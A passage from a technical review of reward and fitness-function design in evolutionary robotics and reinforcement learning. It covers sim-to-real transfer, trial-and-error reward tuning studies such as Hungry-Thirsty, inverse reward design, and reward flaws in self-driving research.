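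In 2000, Nakamura evolved almost the same behaviour with a score that depended only on how early the robot finished, and guided the evolution by changing the robot's starting position. The simulated robot began each trial already holding the peg for the first 100 generations, with the peg directly in front of its gripper for the next 400, and at a random place in the arena for the last 100. This left the robot freer to find its own method, although the designer still had to know that it should learn to carry the peg before learning to find it. Nakamura's controllers ran only in simulation, so only the other experiment, which encoded more of the behaviour, provides evidence of transfer.

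Another remedy is to reward a simpler behaviour at first and later score only the outcome. Nelson and Grant evolved teams of robots that raced to find each other's home marker in a maze. The fitness function mainly rewarded distance travelled when no controller in the population could win a game, and otherwise counted only wins, draws and losses. The controllers' opponents improved along with them, so the task stayed difficult without any change to the scoring. The best controllers worked on real robots and could compete with hand-designed controllers for the same game.

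Divband Soorati and Hamann (2015), in *The Effect of Fitness Function Design on Performance in Evolutionary Robotics*, deliberately varied the amount of prior knowledge in the fitness functions. They took functions from four of the seven classes and evolved controllers in simulation for tasks that included avoiding obstacles and returning to a goal. They then examined how quickly evolution converged, how well the best controllers could adapt, and how the classes compared. Their results confirmed that more prior knowledge can make a task simpler, so they concluded that anyone comparing two studies should check which class of function each one used. The results concern learning and do not show whether the extra knowledge helps or harms a robot outside the simulator.

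### A light on the far side of a wall

Many of the field's experiments required a robot to find a light. Nelson and colleagues point out that rewarding the robot for facing the light, or for ending up near it, relies on an assumption about the surroundings. The reward for ending up near the light relies on the same assumption as the distance bonus in the maze, although it looks like a plain measure of success.

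Some invented numbers show how much this can matter. A robot starts 10 metres from a light in an open arena, and its fitness is

F = 1 − d / 10

where d is its distance from the light, in metres, when the trial ends. The controller that evolves turns until the light is straight ahead, drives forward and stops 0.1 metres away. It arrives in all 20 of its test trials and scores 0.99.

The same controller then faces a wall that stands one metre in front of the light. The wall is six metres wide and low enough for the light to show over it. The robot drives up to the middle of the wall and stays there with its wheels turning. If its own size is ignored, it ends every trial one metre from the light:

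| Controller | Arena | Final distance | Closeness score | Arrivals in 20 trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drives straight at the light | Open | 0.1 m | 0.99 | 20 |
| Drives straight at the light | Walled | 1.0 m | 0.90 | 0 |
| Follows the wall, runs out of time at its end | Walled | 3.2 m | 0.68 | 0 |
| Goes all the way round | Walled | 0.1 m | 0.99 | 20 |

The closeness score drops by only 0.09, while arrivals fall from 100 per cent to zero. If the open arena is a simulator and the walled one is a real room, an engineer who measures closeness in both will report a small sim-to-real gap. That comparison meets Da and colleagues' condition, since it applies the same measure in the same way to both, but closeness is the wrong measure. A longer approach raises the failing robot's score further. A robot that starts 100 metres away, with the score rescaled to match, gets 0.99 for sitting at the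 wall.

More evolution in the walled arena might not help. To get round the wall, the robot has to travel three metres along it, which leaves it √(1² + 3²) ≈ 3.2 metres from the light. A controller that has learned to follow the wall but not to finish the trip scores 0.68, so the algorithm selects the one that stays stuck and scores 0.90. Learning to follow the wall raises the score only if the controller can also complete the detour.

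The formula has the same flaw as the bicycle task in which the agent kept its shaping reward after falling. If the potential of each position is −d/10, the undiscounted potential-based bonuses over a trial add up to 1 − d/10, which is the closeness score. The final potential should be zero, but it is zero only if the robot ends at the light. Setting it to zero in every trial would remove this flaw, but every controller would then score 1, and evolution could not select between them.

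Even so, a closeness score can produce a robot that works. In 2005, Parker and Georgescu rewarded a robot for ending near a light, but they evolved its controller in a simulated arena where many obstacles hid the light. The real robot found the light in all 15 of its trials. Since only the final distance counted, a robot could move away from the light without lowering its score, as long as it ended up nearby. Miglino and colleagues introduced the difficulty in stages, first with a simple wall and then with a dead end from which the robot had to back out. Both experiments included situations where moving closer is not better, which the controller in the invented example never encountered. Pinville, Koos and colleagues make the general point in *How to Promote Generalisation in Evolutionary Robotics* that testing controllers in one or a few environments does not guarantee good performance in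 different ones.

### Jakobi's minimal simulations

Simulator errors are a separate problem. In *Evolutionary Robotics and the Radical Envelope-of-Noise Hypothesis*, Jakobi (1997) set out two conditions that together should be enough for an evolved controller to work despite these errors. He counts a controller as successful if it reliably does its task on the real robot, even if it moves differently than in simulation.

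The conditions depend on a distinction between two parts of a simulator. The base set consists of the interactions that the designer has chosen to model, such as how the wheels respond to the motors. The rest is filler that the simulator needs to run but that has no basis in reality. A controller must be what Jakobi calls base set exclusive, meaning that it relies only on the base set. It must also be base set robust, meaning that it tolerates the inevitable errors in the model of the base set.

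The designer forces controllers to meet the first condition by varying the filler so much between trials that no controller can reliably do well by using it. The designer enforces the second condition by varying the base set too, but only slightly, because no reliable controller evolves if the base set varies too much.

The changes have to come between trials. In earlier experiments, Jakobi and colleagues had included extra noise in every trial, and some controllers evolved to use it. These controllers scored well in simulation but "failed miserably" on the real robot, which lacked the extra noise.

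Jakobi tested the method on a Khepera in a T-shaped maze. A lamp shone from one side of the first corridor, and the robot had to remember which side and turn that way at the junction. The robot's infrared sensors reach only about eight centimetres, so almost everywhere in the maze they give the same readings as they would in an endless straight corridor. Jakobi modelled that corridor and, instead of modelling the junction, filled in the sensor readings there with values that changed from trial to trial. The simulator had about 300 lines of code and two small tables of numbers. Jakobi used a second simulator to train a camera-guided robot to steer towards a triangle and away from a square. In both cases, controllers that were reliable in simulation behaved very robustly in the real world.

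The method closely resembles domain randomisation, which came into wide use some twenty years later. But Jakobi also randomised what the simulator got wrong or left out, which domain randomisation usually does not do.

Neither condition concerns the fitness function. Jakobi assumes that the controllers that do the task are also the ones that score reliably well, but the closeness score violates that assumption. Even if a simulator modelled the wall perfectly and randomised everything else, a controller that parks against the wall could still score 0.90 in every trial, and it would also park there in the real room.

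Some of the method's success also came from the designer's knowledge. In 1998 Jakobi evolved a controller for an eight-legged robot with a fitness function that specified the desired response to each situation: walk forward when the way is clear, turn when a side sensor detects something, and reverse when the bumper touches. The simulator reproduced only the dynamics that Jakobi thought a good solution would need, and any other movement earned very low fitness. After 3,500 generations the controller worked on the real robot. Nelson and colleagues object that this amounts to programming a known solution "in a roundabout way". That is a fair criticism of any claim that the robot discovered how to walk, but the restrictions were useful for an engineer who only wants a robot that walks, because they kept evolution away from movements that the simulator could not predict.

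### Measuring fitness and transfer together

In *Crossing the Reality Gap* (2013), Mouret, Koos and Doncieux credit Jakobi with some success but object that there was no general method for deciding what to randomise and how. A designer may need many experiments to find out, and the choice is especially hard for legged robots. They propose instead to run a few tests on the real robot during evolution to learn where the simulator is accurate.

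They first measured the size of the problem on a four-legged robot with eight motors. Two numbers determined its gait, and a controller's fitness was the distance the robot covered in ten seconds. Over ten runs, the best controllers in simulation covered 1,294 millimetres on average. On the real robot, the same controllers averaged 411 millimetres with a standard deviation of 425, so some walked fairly well and others barely moved.

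The fitness function measured only the outcome and encoded no gait, so the entire loss of 883 millimetres was a sim-to-real gap. Mouret and colleagues attribute most of it to how the simulator handled slipping feet, and to fast, unstable gaits in which small errors grow. When a reward specifies nothing about the method, the robot can end up with one that works only in the simulator.

Because the gaits varied in only two numbers, the researchers could map fitness across the full range. They tested 5,500 gaits on the real robot, which took more than 15 hours of walking, and another 5,500 in simulation. The simulated map had four main peaks, while the real one seemed to have only one important peak. The regions of high fitness overlapped in one small zone, but that zone contained many gaits that covered more than 900 millimetres in both settings, about as far as hand-tuned gaits. An algorithm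 that selected gaits only by simulated distance had no way to favour these over gaits that worked only in simulation.

The transferability approach supplies that reason. It gives each controller a second score, an estimate of how closely its simulated movement matches its real movement, and proceeds as follows:

1. The algorithm tests a few controllers on the real robot and records how far their paths differ from the simulated ones.
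2. From these tests it learns to predict the mismatch for any other controller, using the distance the robot covers in simulation, its average height and its final heading.
3. It evolves the population to do well on both simulated distance and predicted match.
4. Every 20 generations it tests another controller on the real robot, choosing the one that differs most from the rest, and updates the predictions.
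5. At the end, it picks the controller with the greatest simulated distance among those whose predicted match exceeds a threshold set by the user.

Both scores are necessary because a robot that stands still matches its simulation perfectly. With about ten real tests per run, the approach produced gaits that covered similar distances in simulation and in reality. These gaits went further on the real robot than those from any other method in the comparison, including evolution directly on the robot, which used 20 tests. The best possible gaits went further still, covering about 1.5 metres in both settings. *Evolving a Behavioral Repertoire for a Walking Robot* (2013) describes one gait from the transferability approach that covered 1.19 metres in simulation and 1.09 metres in reality.

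The second score encodes knowledge about the simulator rather than about how a robot should walk. Mouret and colleagues expect such knowledge to be fairly easy to learn. For example, a simple threshold on frequency could rule out high-frequency gaits. Engineers who penalise jerky commands write a similar rule by hand, based on experience. The transferability approach derives its rule from measurements on the particular robot. However, this demonstration had only two numbers to optimise and plenty of good solutions.

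By 2013 researchers had extended the approach to walking humanoids and to a six-legged robot that recovers from damage. *Evolutionary robotics* treats recovery from damage as another case of the reality gap, because a broken leg or motor makes the robot less like its simulation. The robot can then look for a gait that its outdated model still predicts correctly, so nobody has to list the possible breakages in advance.

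## Practitioners who tuned a reward in one environment

Reinforcement-learning practitioners mostly find their rewards by trial and error, as designers of evolved robots did with their fitness functions. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) surveyed 24 experts and found that 92 per cent had designed their latest reward this way. So had every group in an earlier survey of driving research. Booth and colleagues also watched 30 people design rewards by hand for a task small enough for a computer to work out the best policy for any reward. More than half misstated the task in their final reward. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) describes the same trial-and-error process with a language model editing the reward.

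### Food in one corner, water in another

The task, Hungry-Thirsty, comes from *Where Do Rewards Come From?* (Singh, Lewis and Barto, 2009). An agent lives on a small grid with internal walls. One randomly chosen corner holds food and another holds water. At each step the agent moves one square, eats or drinks. It can eat only at the food and only when it is not thirsty, and eating relieves hunger for one step. After a drink, thirst returns with probability 0.1 at each step. The true performance measure is the number of steps on which the agent is not hungry. Drinking matters only because a thirsty agent cannot eat. The best policy is to walk to the water and drink when thirsty, and otherwise to walk to the food and eat until thirst returns.

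The obvious reward is 1 for each step without hunger and 0 for every other step. Singh and colleagues compared it with more than 3,000 others, each of which gave one number to every combination of hunger and thirst, and it did very poorly over a lifetime of 75,000 steps. The best reward they found was:

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry | 1.0 | 0.5 |

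A hungry agent therefore loses 0.04 more per step if it is also thirsty. That small penalty was close to ideal. Some rewards made relief from thirst so valuable that the agent drank a great deal and seldom ate.

Singh and colleagues suspect that the obvious reward failed because of how their agent learned. Its estimates of every action's value started near zero. When ordinary steps earn a slightly negative reward, an action the agent has tried soon looks worse than one it hasn't, so it keeps trying new things. The obvious reward is never negative, so it doesn't encourage this exploration. If this explanation is right, the small negative numbers in the table mostly compensate for a learner that explores too little and have little to do with food or water. Booth and colleagues' version of the task supports this explanation. It ran in episodes of 200 steps, and all the available algorithms could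 learn from the obvious reward. For two of them, PPO and A2C, it was the best of the 107 rewards tested.

### Thirty people and four numbers

Booth and colleagues recruited participants at four US research universities. Seventeen were doctoral students, one was a postdoctoral researcher, and the rest were master's students and advanced undergraduates with experience of reinforcement learning. Each had an hour to choose a learning algorithm, its settings and the four numbers in the reward, and thought aloud as they worked. They had to train at least three agents and then submit their best combination, with a $10 bonus for the ten best results. The first 12 participants struggled on a 6×6 grid, so the other 18 worked on a 4×4 grid.

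The food and water moved to new corners each time a participant trained an agent, and the reward was supposed to work wherever they were. To check this, Booth and colleagues calculated the best policy under each submitted reward and discount factor, and compared its score on the true measure with that of the best policy under the obvious reward. No learning algorithm was involved, so a failure here means that the reward itself described the wrong task. The number of participants whose rewards passed was:

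| | 6 × 6 grid | 4 × 4 grid | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food and water at neighbouring corners | 10 of 12 | 15 of 18 | 25 of 30 |
| Food and water at opposite corners | 4 of 12 | 10 of 18 | 14 of 30 |

So 16 of the 30 misstated the task, and at least 11 of them had a reward that was right in the easy layout and wrong in the hard one. One such reward paid −0.05 when the agent was both hungry and thirsty, 0.5 when it was only one of the two, and 1 when it was neither. A rough calculation shows how the layout changes the best policy. Suppose that every drink lasts exactly ten steps, which is the average, and ignore the time spent drinking. With the food 3 steps from the water, the agent walks there (3 steps at 0.5), eats (7 steps at 1) and walks back thirsty (3 steps at −0.05). Its average reward per step is

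(3 × 0.5 + 7 × 1 − 3 × 0.05) / 13 ≈ 0.64

An agent that stands at the water and keeps drinking gets 0.5 per step and never eats, so going for food is better. In the hardest layout of the smaller grid the food is 9 steps away, and the same round trip averages

(9 × 0.5 + 1 × 1 − 9 × 0.05) / 19 ≈ 0.27

Now the best policy under this reward is to stay at the water and go hungry. The participant may not have seen this. Food and water are in opposite corners in a third of the possible layouts, so someone who trained only three agents had roughly a 30 per cent chance of never seeing such a layout.

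The participants' remarks also suggest a more basic error. About 83 per cent of them set the four numbers by rating how good each state was, giving 1 to being neither hungry nor thirsty, −1 to being both, and values in between to the others. But the agent maximises the sum of its rewards, so a middling state that it can stay in for 200 steps may be worth more than a good one that takes effort to reach. Only 30 per cent mentioned that rewards accumulate, although most participants had studied the subject at graduate level. The same mistake caused Randløv and Alstrøm's bicycle to circle. In addition, 97 per cent of participants added shaping that the task did not need.

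### Overfitting to the learner

Booth and colleagues report that 15 of 22 participants (68 per cent) overfitted their rewards to a learning algorithm or its settings. The 22 exclude people who tried only one reward or whose final reward failed even in the easy layouts. The researchers trained new agents on every reward each participant had tried, using standard versions of three algorithms. They counted a final reward as overfitted if, with at least one algorithm, an earlier reward by the same person gave over 20,000 more steps without hunger in a million steps of training. One participant tried a reward that gave about 138,000 steps without hunger with the algorithm DDQN, then submitted one that gave about 1,000.

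I would not rely heavily on the 68 per cent figure as evidence of overfitting. An overfitted reward does better than its rival in the setting where someone tuned it and worse elsewhere. This test checks only whether the reward does worse elsewhere, since it discards the participant's own algorithm and settings, so some of the 15 may simply have picked a bad reward.

The computer experiments in the same paper are cleaner because they change one thing at a time. Booth and colleagues trained agents on 5,196 different rewards and ranked the rewards by how well the agents ate. Then they changed only the discount factor or the learning rate and ranked the rewards again. They compared the rankings with Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical orders, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones. The values ranged from 0.04 to 0.12, so a reward's rank at one setting was almost useless for predicting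 its rank at another. When they changed the algorithm instead, using the smaller set of 107 rewards, the values ranged from −0.08 to 0.25.

The same reward could produce very different scores with different learning algorithms. One scored 232,055 with DDQN and 107 with A2C. Booth and colleagues had picked that pair for its large difference, which tends to exaggerate the gap. A repeat with 30 agents found a smaller gap, with a DDQN average between about 95,000 and 183,000 and an A2C average below 60,000.

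### How the reward takes in its surroundings

In each round of trial and error, the designer keeps whatever edit made the last agent look better. The edit may have described the task more accurately, made up for poor exploration, or suited a layout where the food happened to be close. The designer sees the same improvement in every case, so has no reason to undo the edit.

This can happen when the discount factor changes. At γ = 0.5, a meal nine steps away is worth only 0.002 of its value to the agent, so a designer will need to add a nearer reward, perhaps a bonus for drinking. At γ = 0.99, the same meal keeps most of its value. The agent no longer needs the bonus, which may now give it a reason to stay at the water. Someone reading the four numbers can't tell that they were chosen for a short-sighted learner.

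Singh and colleagues consider this sort of adaptation useful, arguing that the best reward for a limited agent reflects both the agent's structure and the environments it will operate in, and need not closely resemble the true measure. That seems right as long as neither the structure nor the environments change. Booth and colleagues therefore suggest writing the reward twice, once to define the problem and once as a setting of the learning algorithm, so that anyone who changes the algorithm knows which version to revise.

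Moving the food to the opposite corner is a very simple model of how deployment changes the environment. The rules of the grid stayed the same, so inaccurate physics did not cause the failures. This is good evidence that a reward can fail in a new environment even when the simulator is perfect, but weak evidence of how often that happens with real robots. Engineers usually have more than an hour to tune a reward and can test on hardware, but they may also have a dozen terms to get wrong instead of four numbers.

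In *Going Beyond Heuristics by Imposing Policy Improvement as a Constraint* (2025), participants wrote 12 rewards for a simulated robot arm, revising them after seeing videos and learning curves from an algorithm they were given. One participant's reward weighted the penalty on the arm's actions at 1, while the task's original, heavily engineered reward weighted it at 7.5. Videos and learning curves from a simulator may not show which weight a real arm needs.

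### A written reward as evidence

In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) accept that designers will miss things and ask what the robot should do about it. In their example, an engineer wants a robot to reach a target quickly, keeping to dirt paths and off the grass where possible. The engineer tests the reward on maps of dirt and grass, and it works. Later the robot comes across lava, which the engineer never considered. The value the reward gives lava is therefore accidental, and a robot that takes the reward literally may drive into the lava.

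Their robot instead treats the written reward as evidence of what the engineer wants, and only in the environment where the engineer tried it. The key assumption is that people tend to write rewards that produce good behaviour in that environment. Let w be a guess at the true reward, with one weight for each kind of terrain, and let φ be the average amount of each terrain that the robot crosses in training when it follows the written reward. Then

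P(written reward given w) ∝ exp(β w·φ)

where β is larger the more competent the designer. Bayes' rule turns this into a probability for each possible w. The training maps contain no lava, so its entry in φ is zero and its weight drops out of the formula. A true reward that punishes lava severely explains the engineer's choice exactly as well as one that ignores it. The robot therefore learns nothing about lava from the written reward, and it can tell that it has learned nothing.

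It then plans for the worst case among the plausible rewards. In an invented example, each step scores −1, a route across one square of lava takes 4 steps, and the way round takes 8. If the written reward gives lava a weight of 0, a robot that takes that reward literally compares −4 with −8 and crosses. A cautious robot that also considers weights of −10 and +10 finds that crossing could score −14, while the detour scores −8, so it goes round.

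In simulated grid worlds with lava on 5 per cent of the test map, a robot using this method entered lava less often than one that optimised the written reward literally. The method still helped when the robot had no label for lava and had to work from 50 raw sensor values. The task was much harder when the designer's reward relied on a classifier that knew only dirt, grass and the target, because the classifier sometimes mistook lava for the target. Another test used two sensors that agreed in training but disagreed afterwards, just as being close to the light and reaching it no longer coincided once there was a wall. The written reward relied on one sensor, but the robot using this method went to a target that both sensors recognised.

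Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that this caution also makes the robot avoid unfamiliar things that are good. A parcel robot tuned on flat floors might refuse to cross its first door sill and deliver nothing beyond it. They suggest that the robot should ask the designer in such cases. Their method also needs the true reward to be among the candidates, which were all simple weighted sums, and their experiments used no human designers.

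Booth and colleagues' participants partly fill that last gap. At least 11 of them wrote rewards that worked only in the easy layout, which fits the method's model of a designer. But five of the 30 wrote rewards that failed even there, which contradicts the method's central assumption. The 2017 model of the designer also leaves out systematic errors such as grading states one at a time.

### One reward for each environment

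Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018), in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, used the same idea to make the designer's job easier. When a designer tunes one reward for several environments, a change that fixes the behaviour in one often breaks it in another. Their method lets the designer write a separate reward for each environment. It treats each of these as evidence about the true reward, and multiplies the probabilities together to look for the true rewards that best explain them all.

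The participants in the tests were recruited through the crowdwork site Mechanical Turk and were not practitioners. Thirty of them adjusted sliders to set rewards for five grid maps, and 60 did so for a simulated robot arm that had to move around a vase and a person. Designing a reward separately for each environment took 51.4 per cent less time on average than designing one reward for all of them jointly. It also led to 69.8 per cent less regret in new environments, where regret is how far the robot's behaviour falls short of the best possible under the true reward. Regret stayed lower even when the jointly designed reward received the same statistical treatment, so the benefit did not come from the statistics alone.

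The participants could see the path they were supposed to produce, so they did not have to decide what good behaviour looked like. The advantage was clearest when each map contained three or four of the five terrain types, and largely vanished when each had two or all five. The time saving was clear with five maps but not with three, seven or nine.

One of their side results, which applies directly to Hungry-Thirsty, is that maps on which few rewards produce the right path tend to be harder to design for, but a reward that works on one is more likely to be right elsewhere. With food and water in neighbouring corners, 25 of Booth and colleagues' 30 rewards passed, compared with only 14 when they were in opposite corners. A participant would therefore have learned more from a single test in the harder layout than from several in the easier one. For the same reason, an engineer with time to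 simulate one more corridor should probably include a sill.

### Checking a reward before training

Trial and error judges a reward by the policy that one learner gets from it. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, proposed a way to check the reward without training anything. A person ranks some trajectories, which are records of what an agent did over a run, and a program ranks the same trajectories by the return that the reward gives them. The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient is Kendall's tau between the two rankings. If they agree on P pairs and disagree on Q, and there are no ties, it equals

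(P − Q) / (P + Q)

Their example is a car whose reward gives a return of 10 for a safe drive, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. A drive with a 10 per cent chance of crashing has an expected return of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, so the reward ranks it above staying parked, but most people would rather stay parked. The two rankings of these four outcomes agree on the other five pairs, so their rank correlation coefficient is (5 − 1) / 6 ≈ 0.67.

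Potential-based shaping doesn't change the coefficient if the trajectories share the same distribution of starting states, because it shifts all their expected returns equally. A one-sided bonus can change it. With the bicycle's bonus for heading towards the goal, endless circling would rank above arrival. A person wouldn't rank them that way, so the coefficient could have exposed the fault before any training, but only if somebody had included a trajectory of a bicycle going in circles. Muslimani and colleagues recommend gathering varied behaviour from agents partly trained on different rewards, which makes such a trajectory more likely but doesn't guarantee one.

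Eleven practitioners tried the coefficient, again with Hungry-Thirsty. They chose between two ready-made rewards rather than writing their own, and a choice counted as a success if agents learned better from the reward they picked. With only the rewards and an expert's ranking of 12 trajectories, they succeeded 65 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50. Adding the coefficient raised this to 93 per cent, and adding a chart as well raised it to 95. They were also faster on average, though not significantly so, and the timing left out the work of producing the ranking. The "expert" was the true performance measure, so participants could see from the coefficient how closely each reward agreed with the measure used to score the agents. A real expert's ranking would be less reliable.

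*The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026) reports a harder test, in which eleven practitioners tuned the eight weights of a reward for Lunar Lander, a simulation in which a spacecraft has to land on a pad. The expert this time was one of the researchers, who had compared 148 pairs of video clips. Six participants saw the coefficient after every change, and agents trained on their final rewards landed on the pad 63 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for the five participants who did not see it (p = 0.042).

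In groups this small, one person can change the average a great deal. The second group's standard error was also 20 percentage points. If that is the spread across its five members, one person's reward must have landed the craft almost every time and the other four people's rewards almost never. A second successful participant would have doubled the group's average. Even with the coefficient, participants changed the weights 44 times on average, compared with 50 times without it. The environment's default reward had a 100 per cent success rate.

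The researchers therefore also had a program learn the weights from the expert's comparisons, using a smooth version of the coefficient. The program reached 70 per cent on Lunar Lander, which was not significantly different from the result for people who had the coefficient. In the racing game Gran Turismo 7, the researchers learned a reward for fast driving from laps by 19 cars, then used it to train a policy for all 552 cars in the game. Laps averaged 270.7 seconds, compared with 276.0 with the default reward. The reward carried over to cars that had not been used to design it, though the track and simulated physics were the same.

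None of these studies ran a policy on a physical machine, so none measured a sim-to-real gap. The coefficient could in principle help with this gap, since a person can rank recordings of a real robot as easily as simulated ones, but only for rewards that do not depend on privileged information.

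## Reward functions for self-driving cars

Knox and colleagues' review of reward functions for driving, first posted in 2021, covers 19 papers on training cars by reinforcement learning. Thirteen are all the papers the reviewers could find at leading robotics and machine-learning venues, and the other six come from respected venues that specialise in autonomous driving. The reviewers say they chose ten of the 19 arbitrarily for close study. Only one of the ten fully stated its reward function, discount factor, time step and rules for ending a run, so the reviewers wrote to the authors for the missing details. Eight teams explained how they had arrived at their reward, and all eight had tuned a weighted sum of terms by trial and error.

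Knox and colleagues were confident that 13 of the 19 rewards included shaping, and thought that two more arguably did. One of these two penalised distance from the lane centre, but its policy was a low-level module that only had to follow a chosen lane. The other rewarded keeping to the right, which is the law in some US states. Of the ten rewards they studied closely, eight were clearly shaped. None of the papers that presented these eight separated the shaping from the true reward or offered any guarantee that it was safe, and only two acknowledged using shaping.

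### Good habits in the wrong place

The encoded behaviours are sensible on an ordinary stretch of road, but in some situations a good driver would do the opposite of each one. The lane-changing example below comes from the review, and the others are invented.

| What the reward encouraged | Where it is wrong |
|---|---|
| Keeping to the centre of the lane | A cyclist is riding along the edge of the lane |
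| Not changing lanes | Someone in or beside the next lane is behaving unpredictably |
| Steering straight | The road bends |
| Staying out of the oncoming lane | A broken-down lorry blocks the car's own lane |
| Keeping far from other vehicles | The car has to merge into a slow, dense queue |
| Overtaking | The car's exit is just ahead |

A wrong term in a reward function can be too small to do harm. The steering penalty applied to a car learning to drive round a roundabout, where it had to turn. The penalty was half the square of the steering angle in radians, so an angle of 0.2 radians (about 11 degrees) reduced the reward by only 0.02 per step. Driving at the best speed earned 5, so the penalty can hardly have stopped the car from turning.

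The lane-centre term had a visible effect in one paper on training a car for a racing game. The paper reports that the cars did not find the best racing line, partly because "the car will always try to remain in the track center". Of the eight teams, only this one discussed a bad consequence of its own reward shaping.

### Eight checks

Knox and colleagues turned their criticisms into eight sanity checks, which a designer can apply to a reward function for any task. Each looks for one problem:

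1. Unsafe shaping: the reward pays for a manner of driving, and the designer has no good argument that this is harmless.
2. Mismatched preferences: the reward ranks two drives in the opposite order from the one that almost everybody would choose.
3. Undesired risk tolerance: the reward makes a gamble worthwhile that people would refuse.
4. Learnable loopholes: trained policies keep doing something undesirable, and the reward encourages it.
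5. Missing attributes: the reward omits something that matters, such as the passengers' experience.
6. Redundant attributes: two terms count the same outcome, as when a collision penalty and a repair-cost penalty both include damage to the car.
7. Trial-and-error design: the designer tunes the reward to improve the performance of the agents that learn from it.
8. Incomplete description: the publication leaves out part of the problem, such as the discount factor or the rules for ending a run.

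A reward that fails any of the first four checks is faulty. Failing one of the last four is only a warning, though Booth and colleagues' later experiments with Hungry-Thirsty give some reason to take the trial-and-error check seriously. The reviewers found no disastrous loopholes like the one that led the bicycle to circle. They suspect that trial and error is the reason, since a designer who saw a car going in circles would change the reward.

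### Crashing, waiting and arriving

Working out which of two behaviours a reward function scores higher takes only arithmetic. Knox and colleagues compared a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with a car that stays parked. They presume that anyone would prefer the parked car.

One of the rewards they tested comes from a 2018 paper by Isele and colleagues, whose simulated car has to get across an intersection. It deducts 0.01 at every step of 0.2 seconds and 10 for a collision, and pays 1 for reaching the other side. The reviewers assume a path of about 20 metres that takes 4 seconds, or 20 steps, and a time limit of 20 seconds, or 100 steps. Without discounting, the returns are:

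- arriving: 1 − 20 × 0.01 = 0.8
- staying put: −100 × 0.01 = −1
- crashing halfway: −10 − 10 × 0.01 = −10.1

This is the order people would choose, so the reward passes. The reviewers could do this calculation for nine rewards, and only two passed. The other seven score the crash higher than staying parked, though one was for the racing game, where a crash matters less. The reward in the 2017 paper that introduced CARLA, a widely used driving simulator, gives 1 for every metre of progress and deducts 0.00002 for wrecking the car. On a one-kilometre route, crashing halfway scores 501 and staying parked scores 0.

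All seven rewards that failed were shaped and the two that passed were not, but this does not show that shaping caused the failures. The problems with the CARLA reward come from its progress term, which measures an outcome, and from a collision penalty that is far too small by comparison.

Even a reward with the right order can accept too much risk. To measure this, Knox and colleagues look for the crash probability q at which driving and staying put have the same expected return. For the intersection reward,

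0.8(1 − q) − 10.1q = −1

which gives q = 1.8 / 10.9 ≈ 0.165. A car that crashes in one crossing out of seven therefore scores better than a car that refuses to go. At the indifference point there are about five successful crossings for every crash, so the car covers only about 110 metres per collision. The reviewers set the nine rewards beside rough estimates of human crash rates. None of the nine required safer driving than that of a drunk 16- or 17-year-old.

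The time limit is a training convenience, but it can also change the acceptable crash risk. Isele and colleagues allowed 60 seconds instead of 20 when something blocked the car's view, so a car that waits out the limit loses 3 points instead of 1. If a successful crossing still takes 4 seconds, q in the same equation rises to 3.8 / 10.9, or about 35 per cent. The acceptable risk is therefore about twice as high when the car can see less.

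In principle, a larger collision penalty would fix this. Raising the penalty from 10 to about 180,000 would move the indifference point to one collision in 2,000 kilometres. The usual objection is that an untrained car crashes constantly, so such a large penalty would teach it never to move. Knox and colleagues answer that designers could start from a policy that already drives fairly well, or start with a small penalty and raise it to its true value as the driving improves. With the second approach, the early leniency would be an explicit shaping reward that disappears by the end of training.

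The reviewers checked only the reward formulas. They did not test any policy on a road or compare simulated driving with real driving, so their counts measure how common doubtful rewards were, but not how often those rewards caused failures outside the simulator.

### Paying for route completion

In *CaRL*, Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025) tried to remove most of the encoded behaviour from the reward. They compared their reward with that of Roach, a popular driving system from 2021. Roach rewards a car for matching a desired speed, position and heading. Hand-written rules calculate these values, so the car earns the most reward by following the rules, even when another action would be better.

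The Roach reward also had a loophole. At a red light the desired speed is zero, so a stationary car earns the full reward for speed. Lights in CARLA stay red for a long time and turn green only briefly. Some cars learned to stay stopped through the green and wait for the next red. Many stopped doing this later in training, but they still slowed down as they approached green lights.

The CaRL reward at each step is

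r = C × (p₁ × p₂ × …) − T

where C is the percentage of the route that the car completed in that step. Each factor p is 1 unless the car is breaking a soft rule such as the speed limit, in which case it is lower. A collision or another major infraction ends the run, and T is 1 for a collision or a red-light violation and otherwise 0. A car can collect at most 100 points on a route, so waiting around earns nothing.

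Which reward worked better depended on the mini-batch size, the number of samples that the learning algorithm averages for each update. The table gives the driving score, which is the percentage of the route completed, reduced for every infraction. Each figure is an average over five training runs, with the standard deviation between them:

| Reward | 256 samples | 1,024 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Roach | 34 ± 7 | 2 ± 2 |
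| CaRL | 21 ± 11 | 38 ± 3 |

At the usual batch size of 256, the shaped reward worked better than the simple one. This may be why earlier researchers concluded that simple rewards work on empty roads but give too little guidance in traffic. At 1,024, cars trained on the Roach reward got stuck standing still on many routes, since a stationary car can still score perfectly for position and heading. Jaeger and colleagues suspect that larger batches reduce the randomness that would otherwise help the policy escape this behaviour.

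With each reward at its better setting, the scores were 38 and 34, a small difference given the spread between runs. The bigger advantage of the simple reward is that it still works with large batches, which let many simulators collect data in parallel. Trained on 300 million samples, CaRL scored 64. The paper compares this with 22 for Roach, but Roach used its original settings and a thirtieth of the data, so the reward accounts for only part of that lead. A rule-based planner given advance information about which hazards it would meet scored 73.

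The CaRL reward fails the test that Isele and colleagues' reward passed, because it ranks crashing partway along a route above staying put. By the published formula, a crash halfway earns 50 − 1 = 49 points and staying put earns 0. The benchmark's driving score has the same flaw, since completing half a route scores higher than not driving, even after the crash penalty. The reward does discourage crashing during a drive, because a crash forfeits the points for the rest of the route. But it provides no incentive to decline a trip that is too dangerous. Jaeger and colleagues deliberately kept the crash penalty, T, small so that a policy early in training would not lose points by setting off.

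Knox and colleagues also pointed out a problem with rewarding a car for the share of the route it completes. A taxi that always stops halfway and a taxi that cancels half its trips but completes the others both average 50 per cent, so they earn the same average reward, even though Knox and colleagues would much rather use the one that cancels.

### Self-play keeps the lane-centre term

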